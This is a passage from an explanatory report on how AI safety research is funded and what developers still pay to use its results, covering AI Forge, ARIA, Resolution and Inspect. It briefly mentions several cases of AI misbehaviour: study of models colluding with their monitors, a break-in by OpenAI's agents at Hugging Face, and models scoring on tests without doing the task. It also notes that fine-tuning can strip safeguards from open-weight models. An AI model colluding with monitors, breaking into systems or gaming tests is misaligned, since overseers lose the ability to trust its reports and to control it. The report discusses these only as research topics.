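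| Research on deliberate attacks | Excluded | One of the main areas |
| Expected users of the results | Anyone who can read a paper | Forum participants, and others if the teams release their code |
| Known awards | 11, worth $10.9 million | None by late August 2026 |

The first round had closed by the end of August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, the page where universities sign up. The forum then had no active projects or published outcomes. In November the home page had a second list, of nine problems, but no mention of awards from the first round. For now, AI Forge's rules are the only evidence of how widely it will share its results.

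### From a public good to a club good

The main rule is in DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the request for information sent to universities with the launch. The agency intends the forum's members to share the intellectual property from the projects, "preferably under liberal open-source licensing". Its example is the MIT License, which lets anyone who has the code use, change and sell it. DARPA told universities not to reply if they could not accept a shared arrangement.

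Sharing inside the forum is therefore a condition of entry, while open-source licensing is a preference. The instructions for the first round went further. GovSignals tells applicants that projects "should use" permissive open-source licences. It encourages Apache 2.0 and allows an equivalent licence if the government approves. A team that follows this advice gives up the right to charge for its software.

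Still, an open-source licence does not require anyone to publish. It sets out what people may do with a copy once they have one. A team could share its code with the forum under Apache 2.0 without posting it publicly. Members would be free to pass it on, but outsiders would get it only if someone chose to release it.

There are reasons to think that forum members would publish their results. Applicants must keep their work within the rules for "fundamental research", which in US policy means research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The forum also includes well over a hundred universities, and many of its academics would rather publish their work than keep it private. A group this large would find it hard to keep results secret. But the same request for information included a question about whether universities could handle controlled or classified material, so some later projects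 may be less open than the first ones.

If the results do stay inside, AI Forge turns a public good into a club good. Eight hundred companies could still use the method as easily as eight, but the forum can now keep others out. In the earlier notation, suppose *n* developers would each gain *v* from a method and *m* of them belong to the forum. The members together gain *mv*. The outsiders lose (*n* − *m*)*v*, and excluding them saves almost nothing because the method costs so little to send. Arrow objected to this waste when he argued that every existing discovery should be available to all for no more than the cost of transmitting it.

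In the invented example with two developers, suppose large Developer A belongs to the forum and small Developer B does not. Public money pays the $50 million research cost, so A's total falls from $352 million to $302 million. B still faces the full $55 million and has to find the method itself or, more likely, do without. If B does repeat the search, A, B and the taxpayer together spend $407 million, as much as the two developers would have spent working in secret with no subsidy. The subsidy cuts costs by 14% for A, which could more easily afford the method, but doesn't help B, whose decision it might have changed.

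Foreign developers are most clearly outside the forum. DARPA invited only US universities to apply, and project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can work on a project if they get approval. In its guide for applicants, DARPA says it aims to draw frontier companies into this research so that American dominance in AI rests on secure and reliable systems. A French or Chinese developer can expect to get only what the members of such a forum publish, although an accident with that developer's models could hurt Americans too.

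Small firms can take part only indirectly. DARPA describes the industry members as frontier AI companies, which leaves out a start-up that adapts someone else's model for hospitals. Such a start-up could join a university's project as a partner if Riverside approved, and would then know that project well, but it would not be a member. The open-source community, the loose network of people who build and improve freely available models and tools, has no organisation that could become a member. It would gain the most from a permissive licence, provided that somebody posts the code.

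Even a permissive licence may not give outsiders a complete tool. Applicants must declare any existing intellectual property they bring to a project, including code that others may not freely use. If a new method works only with a company's closed software, or if the team developed it through privileged access to a company's model, an outsider who downloads the new part has to rebuild the rest.

### What the agencies and the companies gain

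The agencies' argument for spending public money differs from Arrow's. DARPA argues that military and intelligence users need AI that works under life-or-death conditions, and that companies neglect such problems because they offer little immediate commercial return. Arrow was worried about inventors who could not charge everyone who benefited, whereas here the main beneficiary is the government, which can pay for what it wants. In that respect AI Forge resembles research that a customer orders for its own needs, and such a customer has less reason to care whether anyone else gets the results.

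For that money, the agencies get research on their own problems, tested on more powerful models than a university could afford. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme at DARPA, said that this kind of work needs both massive scale and deep, mission-driven research, which is difficult to pursue in a company or a university alone. There are no results yet, but DARPA hopes that early ones will persuade the companies to invest in the same problems. If that happened, public money would draw in private spending rather than crowd it out.

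They have already gained a directory of people. The request for information asked each university to name its relevant staff, describe its computing facilities, and say whether it had ever signed a subcontract with government terms in 30 days or less. DARPA received nearly 130 replies. It warned that it would share them with the forum's members, including representatives of the frontier companies once they joined, but not with the public. A company in the forum would therefore have an advantage over rivals outside it in recruiting, because it would learn which experts work at which universities.

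DARPA tells the companies that taking part will strengthen their credibility in national security and let them help shape the tools that verify future AI systems. That influence is valuable to a company that hopes to sell to the government, because a test designed around its own models will probably suit them better than one designed around a rival's. DARPA calls the research "pre-competitive", meaning it is early enough for rivals to share without giving away their products.

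The best defence of a closed forum is that the companies might not contribute without some exclusive benefit. They are supposed to bring expertise, computing and models that the NSF's grants never included, and methods tested at the companies' scale could cost a developer less to adopt. There may also be a security argument for withholding some work on attacks, although DARPA's preference for open-source licences suggests it does not expect this to apply to most projects.

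But members would keep most of their advantages even if every project published its code. They would still choose the problems, meet the researchers, read the universities' replies and see the demonstrations first. The government would lose nothing, since it can use a published method as easily as a private one. Requiring each team to publish its code at the end of its year would therefore do little harm to the forum, and would let Developer B use the method by paying only to fit and run it.

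## Two large bets by ARIA and Coefficient Giving

UK AISI divided up to £27 million among 60 alignment projects, and the two American programmes also set out to support many university teams. Two other funders have each made one large bet instead. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that backs ambitious research it thinks would not otherwise happen, put £59 million into work on proving mathematically that a system is safe before anyone relies on it. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has committed up to $160 million to one new laboratory, Resolution.

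### How a safety proof works

ARIA's programme, Safeguarded AI, began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. ARIA originally described it as a general AI workflow for building specialised agents that manage power grids and similar systems, with numerical guarantees of their performance. ARIA hoped that governments and companies would then agree to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that required such a guarantee first.

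Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis she published as the programme's director in May 2026, explains the parts of a guarantee:

- A model is a mathematical description of the setting. It covers the states the setting can be in and how it moves between them, including by chance.
- A specification states which behaviour is acceptable. It might cap the probability of some harm, perhaps by comparison with what would have happened if the system had done nothing.
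- A certificate is evidence that the system meets the specification, in a form that a computer program can check.

An invented example, far simpler than anything ARIA funds, shows how they fit together. An AI system orders one drug for a hospital store. In the model, the stock rises by one box a day with probability 2/3 and falls by one box with probability 1/3, with no upper limit. The specification requires a store starting with ten boxes to have less than a 0.1% chance of ever running out.

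The certificate is a formula that gives every stock level *x* a danger score, *V(x)* = (1/2)^*x*. An empty store scores 1, and a store with ten boxes scores 1/1024. The checker has to confirm that the score does not rise on average from one day to the next:

2/3 × *V(x + 1)* + 1/3 × *V(x − 1)* = 1/3 × *V(x)* + 2/3 × *V(x)* = *V(x)*.

By a standard theorem of probability, if a score is never negative and does not rise on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. The store's chance of running out is therefore at most 1/1024, just under 0.1%, and the system passes.

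The right formula takes some ingenuity to find but only one line of arithmetic to check, and the whole programme depends on this difference. AI agents can do the searching without being trusted, because a small checking program accepts or rejects whatever they find. In a real power grid the formula would be too complicated for anyone to write down, so researchers train a neural network to act as the score. Checking the network is harder than checking one line of arithmetic, but still much easier than finding the network.

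The proof applies only to the model. If deliveries are less reliable than the model assumes, and the stock is as likely to fall as to rise, the store is certain to run out eventually. The checker would still accept the certificate, because it has no information about the real store.

Most of ARIA's money goes to making this process work for large systems. Engineers already describe their systems in many mathematical languages, and ARIA wants a common one for combining these descriptions. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases. Other teams are building a store for models and proofs that many AI agents can use at once, and interfaces that help people write and inspect specifications. A fourth group studies who should decide how much risk a specification allows.

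### A programme that changed course

ARIA originally planned to concentrate its funding even more. Its call (ARIA, 2025) offered £18 million to one organisation to do all the programme's machine learning research. Up to five teams had already received money to spend three and a half months preparing proposals when ARIA cancelled the competition.

David Dalrymple, the director at the time, gave the reason in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the skills the grant was meant to develop. He had already concluded that he would probably select nobody. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop, Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed to do so.

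ARIA tested for crowding out by asking whether companies would produce the result without its funding. It decided that they would, and moved the £18 million to the shared tools instead of awarding it. Few funders do this so late in a competition, and ARIA was probably right to, though teams had already spent time writing proposals.

ARIA also dropped the second phase of its applications work, though it is letting the teams already funded finish. ARIA (2024) had budgeted £5.4 million for a first phase of ten teams and £8.4 million for a second. Nine teams took part in the first phase, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA writes on the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, that rapid progress had disproved its assumption that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Ammann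 adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper now looks less likely to come in time.

ARIA replaced it with a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects (*Safeguarded AI*, 2026). ARIA plans to fund three to six "blue teams", at £2.5–3.5 million each, to build security software and prove that it works as specified. A separate "red team", with £2–3 million, will try to break what they build. Each eight-week cycle consists of six weeks to build and prove, one week of attacks and one week to choose the next target. ARIA has since reopened the call for blue teams on a rolling basis. It promised on its page for applicants, also called *Safeguarded AI*, to announce the winners of the first round "in the coming months".

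| Part of the programme | Money announced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | No separate figure | 22 projects, at least seven now closed |
| Platform and interfaces | £14.2 million | Three to six teams planned, with a review after a year |
| Machine learning | £18 million | Cancelled, money moved to the shared tools |
| First applications | £5.4 million | Nine teams, continuing to the end of their projects |
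| Second applications phase | £8.4 million | Dropped |
| Cybersecurity | £20 million | Call opened in May 2026 |

The theory list comes from ARIA's *Funded projects*, and the platform figures come from Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for applicants. ARIA still gives the programme's total as £59 million. The four sums in the table that ARIA did not drop, including the £18 million it moved, add up to £57.6 million. That leaves £1.4 million for 22 theory projects and all the social science, which looks too little. Either the total is out of date or ARIA spent less on some part than it announced.

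The change of direction matters for the alignment tax because a gatekeeper would have given AI developers a new way to deploy their own systems safely, whereas verified security software mostly protects other people's systems, including from attackers who use AI. Developers may also get some protection, since ARIA's possible targets include the software that runs AI models for users, where a flaw could expose customers' data or let someone steal the model. Dalrymple expects frontier companies to train models on the toolkit's problems, because a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests. If he is right, some companies would adopt the tools for commercial reasons that have little to do with safety.

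### What each user would still pay

Ammann says the shared tools will be open source or permissively licensed by default, so any company in any country could use them. In cybersecurity, ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs but lets them own the software. If a team has not moved towards selling or deploying its software within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights or make the team release the software. Users may therefore have to pay for a product even though the explanation of why it is secure is free to read.

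Users cannot download a model of their own setting. SAILS, one of the first applications teams, works on the supply of medicines. The team, led by two executives of the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library and mathematical models of how its supply chains operate. A power company could reuse ARIA's tools but would learn almost nothing about its grid from those interviews.

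Specifications are just as particular. One of ARIA's suggested targets is the control software for a private network built on WireGuard, a system for encrypted connections. The specification is that only authorised devices can find and reach the machines the network's policy allows them to, even as devices join, change keys or lose access. Another target is a server for SSH, the standard way of logging in to a remote computer, where the danger is that a stranger sends it malicious data before logging in. A team that moved from the first target to the second could keep its tools and experience, but it would have to work out a new threat, write a new specification and prove that the software meets it.

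Proofs used to be the main expense. ARIA's call cites seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify, or fewer than 350 lines per person per year. AI is making this part cheaper. The call also cites a test in which ordinary language models, given only specifications, wrote verified code for 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny and 27% in Lean. But because the test supplied the specifications, it measured only the writing of code and proofs, which AI is already good at.

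Suppose a company pays £200,000 for the model and specification of one system and £800,000 for the proof (both figures are invented). If AI made proofs free, the company would save 80% but still pay £200,000 for every new system. ARIA's work on interfaces might lower that remaining cost by helping people write and check specifications faster, but somebody who understands the setting has to read the result. Ammann expects that as proofs get cheaper, more will depend on the specification and the assumptions around it.

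The cybersecurity budgets give a rough idea of real costs. A blue team's project lasts at most 15 months, enough for eight cycles. If the team finished one component per cycle, each component would cost between £310,000 and £440,000, including up to £200,000 for computing. These are expert teams working at the limits of the method, so later users could pay less, but they would not have ARIA's red team. ARIA pays for the red team's attacks because a specification can omit something important, which a user who relied on the proof alone would miss.

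| What a user needs | Who supplies it | What it costs in a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling language, proof store and checker | ARIA's teams, free by default | Staff who can use them |
| Model of the setting | The user and its experts | Most of the full price |
| Specification | The user and its experts | Most of the full price, and more when threats change |
| Certificate | AI agents using the tools | Computing, probably falling over time |
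| Monitoring while the system runs | The user | A running cost |

The last row applies mainly to physical systems. Ammann describes controllers that work with a backup that can take over and a monitor that checks whether the real world still matches the model. The monitor addresses the hospital store's problem because it could detect that deliveries were arriving less often than expected. The user has to keep the monitor running for as long as the system operates.

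In alignment tax terms, ARIA is paying a research cost to lower per-model costs. The saving could be large for a company that verifies one widely used component and sells it to thousands of customers. It is smaller for a hospital or factory with a unique setting.

### Resolution and its $160 million

In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, previously AISI's chief scientist, co-founded Resolution, a non-profit alignment laboratory first called Sequent. The other founders came from AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a research non-profit that has since merged into Resolution.

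Resolution wants to give people good reason, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, to expect that the system will behave as intended. It argues that companies' current methods work but give little insight into when they will stop working. It is therefore seeking a better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn, and an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough time and data. Resolution does not expect to prove this for neural networks as they are, but hopes to prove it under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

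One method it has in mind is debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Theorists might show that honest arguments win when both sides play as well as possible, but that would be no use if ordinary training never got the systems to that point. Researchers in learning theory, a different branch of theory, may be able to tell whether it does. The founders think researchers in the two fields should work in the same building, because if separate groups swap ideas every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have only a handful of chances to build on each other's work.

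They also plan to give much of the research to AI systems, which can now run experiments and do some original mathematics. Proofs help show which results are real. The founders admit that AI systems make mistakes that are hard to catch when the work depends on judgement, and they are not confident that automated research will succeed in time.

In July, Coefficient Giving agreed to fund Resolution, which reports a firm $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The founders had sought between $100 million and $150 million. They aim to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years of the launch, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that they were approaching 30 within a couple of months.

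The firm part of the grant includes a small budget, of unstated size, for grants to others. Resolution intends to spend it on good alignment research elsewhere and on infrastructure that the whole field uses. Some of the money can therefore reach smaller groups without a separate competition, but those groups would apply to an organisation that may be competing with them for staff and ideas.

Resolution's default is to publish openly and quickly, after checking whether a result could help someone do harm. It hopes to share its tools for automated research with similar non-profits where possible. But companies may require tight security before letting it use their most advanced models, and it does not yet know how that will affect sharing. The papers are therefore likely to be a public good, while the tools may be a club good or stay within the laboratory. Openness is the laboratory's own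 policy, and its account of the grant does not mention openness as a condition.

A developer that wants to use the results will have to pay for some of the work itself. Resolution is buying computing for AI reasoning and for small and medium experiments, but it has ruled out large training runs, so each developer would have to test whether a method works at full scale. Debate would then add a cost for each model, because the developer has to generate and judge arguments throughout training. Findings about how training works could be cheaper to adopt if they only change settings that developers choose anyway. Some of the research may also prove that a popular method cannot be trusted, which would save developers no money and might force them to spend more.

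### Speed and scale

Coefficient Giving has also spread its money widely. Its 2025 call for proposals reportedly offered about $40 million across 21 research areas, an average of less than $2 million each. The firm part of the Resolution grant alone is 2.7 times the whole call. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026), from an institute at Ohio State University, reports that the university's staff had received a smaller sum from the foundation, just over $800,000, for work on several problems, including whether language models might collude with the systems that monitor them.

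One large grant can fund some things that many small grants cannot. Protecting a model costs about the same whether ten people use it or eighty. A large laboratory can spread that expense over all its projects, while a small group may be unable to afford it and so lose access to the best models. Engineering costs for automated research can be spread in a similar way. At 80 staff, the firm grant would come to $1.35 million per person, which leaves a good deal for computing after salaries.

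Coefficient Giving also decided quickly. Resolution says that six weeks passed between its first conversation with the foundation and confirmation of the grant. AISI took nearly seven months from opening its fund to naming recipients, and ARIA's cybersecurity timetable allowed about ten weeks from opening the call to notifying applicants. AISI spent part of the extra time comparing applications from an open call, which lets a funder discover people it has never heard of. Coefficient Giving could move quickly because it was judging one proposal from a well-known scientist.

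Hiring also limits how fast the laboratory can spend the money on research. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce in the field, that it may recruit people whom others need to start new groups, and that it has no plans to train early-career researchers. To the extent that its staff would have done alignment research elsewhere, the grant moves expertise more than it adds to it. Several people have already left AISI for Resolution, including part of the team that ran the Alignment Project.

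### The risk of backing the wrong idea

Resolution responds to the obvious worry by pointing to the variety of its research. It is pursuing several lines of research, each under a director with substantial freedom, and says that all of them could fail. This variety protects the funder less if they are likely to fail together.

Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas, each with an independent 10% chance of working (the numbers are invented). The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If all ten also depend on automated research working, and that has a 50% chance, the probability drops to about 33%. Splitting the ideas among ten laboratories would not help if all ten relied on automation. It would help if some did not, and a funder that backs 21 areas is more likely to include such groups. Arrow wanted variety in early research for much the same reason.

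A central assumption behind ARIA's programme failed within two years of its start. The programme no longer had a reason to train special models, and an international gatekeeper seemed much less likely. It recovered because ARIA had released the money in stages and still held the £18 million. ARIA also gave the platform teams a "go/no-go" review after their first year.

The Resolution grant is also staged, with about a third of it conditional. But the conditions concern staff and computing, so the foundation has agreed to pay more if the laboratory grows, whether or not its ideas are working. Tying the money to positive results would penalize Resolution for reporting obstacles, which it says it will publish along with its successes. Even so, outside researchers could have reviewed whether the work was informative, regardless of whether the results were encouraging.

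### Dependence and accountability

Coefficient Giving is currently Resolution's only funder, and other groups depend on it too. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, the non-profit that investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face, relies on a $36 million grant from the same foundation. Dozens of small grants from one foundation would not remove this dependence, because all the recipients could lose their money at once if its priorities changed, however different their research was.

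Resolution wants to raise larger sums from several sources later, and mentions the OpenAI Foundation and the money that Anthropic's stock market listing may create. Those sources would reduce its dependence on one donor but tie its income to the success of the companies whose methods it examines. The founders say they stayed outside the companies partly because they "might need to yell" if alignment turns out to be very hard. If such a warning slowed the industry, it could also reduce the wealth of the people funding Resolution. ARIA does not have this conflict, though its programmes depend on public budgets.

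Coefficient Giving works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and their grants are private decisions about private money. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reports that the two foundations have promised $4.5 billion over three years to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes. Compared with that, $160 million is a risk the donors can afford, and they bear the loss if the bet fails. But a grant this large also influences which ideas about safety get staff and computing, and people outside the foundation have no vote on that.

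ARIA also gives its directors a lot of freedom. They choose their own portfolios after expert review and justify the choice internally, and a short series of conversations was enough to end the £18 million competition. But ARIA published its calls, selection criteria and original thesis, and when it changed its mind it explained which assumptions had failed. Anyone can compare the 2024 and 2026 plans and judge whether taxpayers got a good deal. Resolution's announcement gives the size of its grant and the conditions attached, but not the alternatives the foundation turned down.

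## Inspect, free testing software from a public institute

Most of the grants described so far have yet to produce a method that a developer can use. AISI has also written its own software package for testing AI models, Inspect, which any developer can already download for free. Inspect shows how much a developer still has to pay when one part of safety work is free.

### One test from start to finish

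The introductory example in UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation adapts the Sally-Anne test from child psychology. In the classic version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs will expect Sally to look in the basket.

Inspect needs a set of tasks, called a dataset. Here the dataset is a table with questions in one column and correct answers in the other. In one row, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the answer is the pantry.

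The solvers come next. They are the steps that lead from a question to a final answer. The example chains three. The first prompts the model to reason step by step, the second sends the question and collects the reply, and the third has the reply criticised and asks for an improved version. A scorer then compares the final answer with the one in the table. Here the scorer is a language model, because a reply may run for a paragraph before naming the pantry, and a simple text comparison could mark it wrong.

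A tester runs Inspect with a one-line command that names the test and the model. To test another company's model, the tester usually changes the model name in the command and supplies a key for that company's service. Inspect saves a log of each question, reply and score. The tester can open a failed question in the log and see whether the model reasoned badly or the scorer made a mistake.

Anyone reading this log closely would notice that the question about Hannah does not test whether the model understands false beliefs, because she moved the sweater herself. A question about Noah would have tested that ability. The other question in the documentation asks where some boots were at the beginning, which only requires memory. A good dataset includes easy questions for comparison, but a model could answer both of these correctly without understanding false beliefs. Inspect cannot check whether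 the questions measure the intended ability.

### Licence, contributors and the shared library

JJ Allaire, the founder of the software company RStudio, built Inspect during a sabbatical at AISI, according to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025). AISI released it in May 2024 under the MIT License, which DARPA also gives as its example for AI Forge. Users do not have to apply, join anything or be in a particular country. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) explains that AISI wanted to build trust and encourage others to take part.

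More than 240 people had contributed to Inspect by June 2026, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, but a few of them did most of the work. Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*, a record of the public code repository from about September 2025, shows 1,613 proposed changes from 155 accounts. Three accounts, two of them in Allaire's name, submitted 1,000 of these changes (62%).

Some outsiders have still contributed a lot. On Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, one programmer reported working on Inspect for seven months instead of the planned two. The maintainers accepted 56 of the programmer's changes to Inspect and related packages. Meridian Labs, a non-profit that Allaire has since founded, built one of its packages on part of that work.

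AISI also started a shared library of ready-made tests, Inspect Evals, with the Vector Institute in Canada and Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit. Researchers who invent a test usually publish code written for a single paper, and few maintain it afterwards. The library's volunteers and staff rewrite such tests to run in Inspect. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) reports more than 70 tests after eight months, and by June 2026 the library had over 200.

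### Who uses Inspect

The clearest adopters are organisations that test other people's models. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, dropped its own testing software after a three-month trial of Inspect. It wanted secure environments for testing agents, among other features that would have taken it months to build. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* also praises AISI's developers, who often answered complex questions within hours. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, built its cloud testing platform on Inspect. CAISI, the American government's centre, based its version of a hacking test called Cybench on the library's copy. All three avoided some of the duplicated work that Arrow objected to.

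There is less evidence about developers, and the best of it concerns Anthropic. The company's alignment testing tool, Petri, uses an "auditor" model to test another model in simulated situations. A "judge" model then scores the transcripts for deception, flattery, cooperation with harmful requests and similar behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI lists Petri among the extensions to Inspect, so at least part of Anthropic's safety testing appears to run on AISI's software, though its other tests may not.

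For the other large developers, the public signs are easy to misread.

| Developer | Public link with Inspect | Does it show that the developer uses Inspect? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Petri, an extension to Inspect, in its alignment assessments | Yes, for those assessments |
| OpenAI | Its SWE-Lancer test, made of freelance programming jobs, is available in Inspect | No |
| Google | The library includes tests from Google DeepMind | No |
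| Meta | Its MLGym-Bench test for AI research agents is available in Inspect | No |
| xAI | Inspect can send questions to xAI's models | No |

The OpenAI and Meta entries come from UK AISI's *Evals*, the catalogue of tests that run in Inspect. A listing there shows only that somebody adapted the test for Inspect. OpenAI can run SWE-Lancer on its own software, and a developer can use Inspect for private questions that appear in no catalogue. A company's published results don't necessarily show whether it used Inspect either. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has sections on CyberGym and the Virology Capabilities Test, but many programs could run those tests.

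When UK AISI described Inspect's users in June 2026, it named Apollo, METR and unspecified government institutions, but no frontier developer. Its 2024 announcement of the library listed "frontier labs" among the contributors without naming them. Inspect had 1.9 million downloads in one month of 2025, but automated systems often reinstall a package each time they run, so downloads are a poor measure of how many people use it.

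Free software is worth most to groups that would otherwise have to write their own. Large developers probably save less than Apollo did, because they were testing models before Inspect existed and already have software that suits their own systems.

### What a developer still pays

Most of the cost of testing has to be paid again for each model. Part of the cost is computing, which depends on the number of questions, the number of attempts at each and the price of an attempt.

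In the Sally-Anne example, a single question takes four requests to a model: the first answer, the criticism, the improved answer and the marking. A thousand questions would take 4,000 requests. Petri needs three models where a simple test needs one, because it adds an auditor and a judge. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes testing 14 models with 111 starting instructions. Even one conversation for each pairing would make 1,554 conversations, and the auditor and judge must be paid for in each.

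Tests of agents, which work through a task in many steps, can cost far more. At each step the model typically rereads everything that has happened so far. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens, the word fragments in which companies measure text. A task of *N* steps then requires the model to read

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *N*) = 500 × *N* × (*N* + 1) tokens.

The model reads 55,000 tokens in a ten-step task and 5.05 million in a hundred-step task, about 92 times as many. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, three attempts at each of 500 tasks would cost about $83 with ten steps and $7,575 with a hundred, excluding the text the model writes. Companies often charge less for rereading recent text, which would reduce the difference. A developer testing its own model pays its own computing costs rather than the retail price.

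The published figures cover hardware and time more often than money. The library's package page, UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), gives no price for a run but recommends 100 gigabytes of free disk space for the whole collection. Most tests need only half a gigabyte of memory, but some of Google DeepMind's need up to 32. RExBench, one of the most demanding tests in UK AISI's catalogue, asks agents to extend existing AI research. It requires a data-centre graphics processor, and the longer of its two tasks takes about two and a half hours even with the reference solution.

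The catalogue also has cheaper versions of some tests. FeatureBench, a programming test, has 200 tasks, but its "Lite" version uses 30, which would cut the computing by roughly 85%, and is meant to rank models in the same order. A ranking is more useful to a customer choosing between models than to a developer doing safety work, who needs to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all.

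Staff costs are harder to cut. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal from autumn 2025, includes feedback from six AISI staff and two at CAISI. Some users did not trust the library's versions of the tests and ran their own checks, duplicating one another's work. Some faults crash a test and are easy to spot, but others go unnoticed, such as a badly configured tool or a model that finds a way to score points without doing the task. The original researchers did not design most of these tests to inform high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model. AISI wrote the software and still had to pay for what it called one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world.

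Developers also have to make testing secure, because in many tests a model writes and runs code. This has to happen in an isolated environment, or sandbox, where the code can do no damage. Inspect supports sandboxes, but someone has to provide the machines, choose the right level of isolation and control what the model can reach. In June 2026 UK AISI wrote that every team attempting serious evaluation was building this kind of infrastructure from scratch. It published its own approach as a free guide, the Engineering Playbook, with code for the parts it could release. The guide can save a developer design work, but the developer still has to pay for the machines and the engineers who run them.

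Finally, the software keeps changing. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists ten new versions in September 2026. Inspect also depends on about 40 other packages, whose owners change them without consulting AISI. Arcadia reported that an update to one of Hugging Face's packages had stopped some tests in the library from working, and that changes like this can alter a test without anyone noticing. A developer comparing this year's model with last year's therefore has to check that the test has stayed the same.

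None of these costs depends much on how many customers a developer has. In the invented example with two developers, suppose a full set of tests costs each $1 million per model. That is 0.01% of large Developer A's yearly computing bill and 1% of small Developer B's. Inspect gives both the same software, but B must spread the remaining cost over far fewer sales.

### Who pays for the upkeep

AISI was still listed as Inspect's author in September 2026, but it now shares the work with others. Allaire works at Meridian Labs. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Inspect as one of the tools that Meridian hosts. Anthropic transferred Petri's development to Meridian so that others would see the results as neutral. It is unclear how AISI and Meridian divide the cost of Inspect.

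Arcadia's appeal gives a much better idea of what the test library costs. AISI had paid Arcadia to manage it since January 2025, for work worth about £110,000 in total. Arcadia then asked for enough to double its team from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3. AISI offered £53,000 for September to November 2025, which was enough for 1.2 staff after 20% VAT, a sales tax that the earlier contracts had not included.

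Arcadia sought another $50,000 from private donors, which would bring the three-month budget to £90,000 and pay for the team of three. At that rate, a year's upkeep would cost £360,000, roughly half a per cent of AISI's annual budget. The library had about 90 tests at the time, so upkeep would cost about £4,000 per test.

One of the donors, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from a fund he distributes and wrote that a large funder should be paying hundreds of thousands or even millions. The library's upkeep is a public good, so Apollo, METR, CAISI and AISI could each leave the others to fund it.

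Inspect would remain available if public funding stopped altogether, because the MIT License lets anyone keep using and changing the software. But it would need constant work to keep up with new models and with the packages it depends on. Meridian or a large user might take over this maintenance. There were 550 copies of the code on the hosting site GitHub by June 2026, according to Good First Issue, but most such copies exist so that someone can propose a change, and few of their owners would maintain the software.

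Arcadia expected to have only two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most contributors within three days. It warned that if nobody made up the shortfall, it might have to cut its engineers' hours so far that most reviews and bug fixes would "essentially come to a halt". The shortfall arose because the contract was smaller than the maintainers needed, not because AISI had withdrawn.

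By November 2026 another London non-profit, Generality Labs, was maintaining the library. Generality Labs accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Anyone else can list a test in a register that links to code kept elsewhere. This should reduce the maintainers' work, but it leaves outside contributors to maintain their own tests, and they are often the same researchers whose neglected code the library was meant to replace.

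## Two published safety methods and what developers still pay to use them

Inspect helps a developer find out whether a model is dangerous. Two other published methods reduce the danger, and cost figures are available for both. Data filtering removes dangerous technical text before training, so a developer pays for it mainly once per model. Classifiers screen users' requests and the model's answers, so a developer pays for them as long as it serves the model.

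### Keeping dangerous text out of the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, when it learns to predict text from hundreds of millions of documents. Some of these describe laboratory work that could help someone make a biological weapon. Many developers rely on later training to make the model refuse questions about such work. This protects open-weight models poorly, because anyone can download them and train them further (fine-tuning). At most several hundred steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo earlier safeguards.

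In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that had never been trained on the dangerous text would resist tampering for longer. The team came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, AISI and the University of Oxford, and included Geoffrey Irving, who later co-founded Resolution. AISI's staff time was publicly funded. The cloud company CoreWeave donated processors for developing the filters, and a $476,000 computing contract covered the pretraining runs.

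Their filter starts with a search for technical terms. The researchers took 15,231 scientific papers that biosecurity specialists had marked as related to biological threats, and used a language model to pick out terms that rarely appear in general text. They dropped terms that were also common in other biology papers, which left 6,178. Any document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. About 92% of web documents pass this step, which takes little computation because a word search needs no AI.

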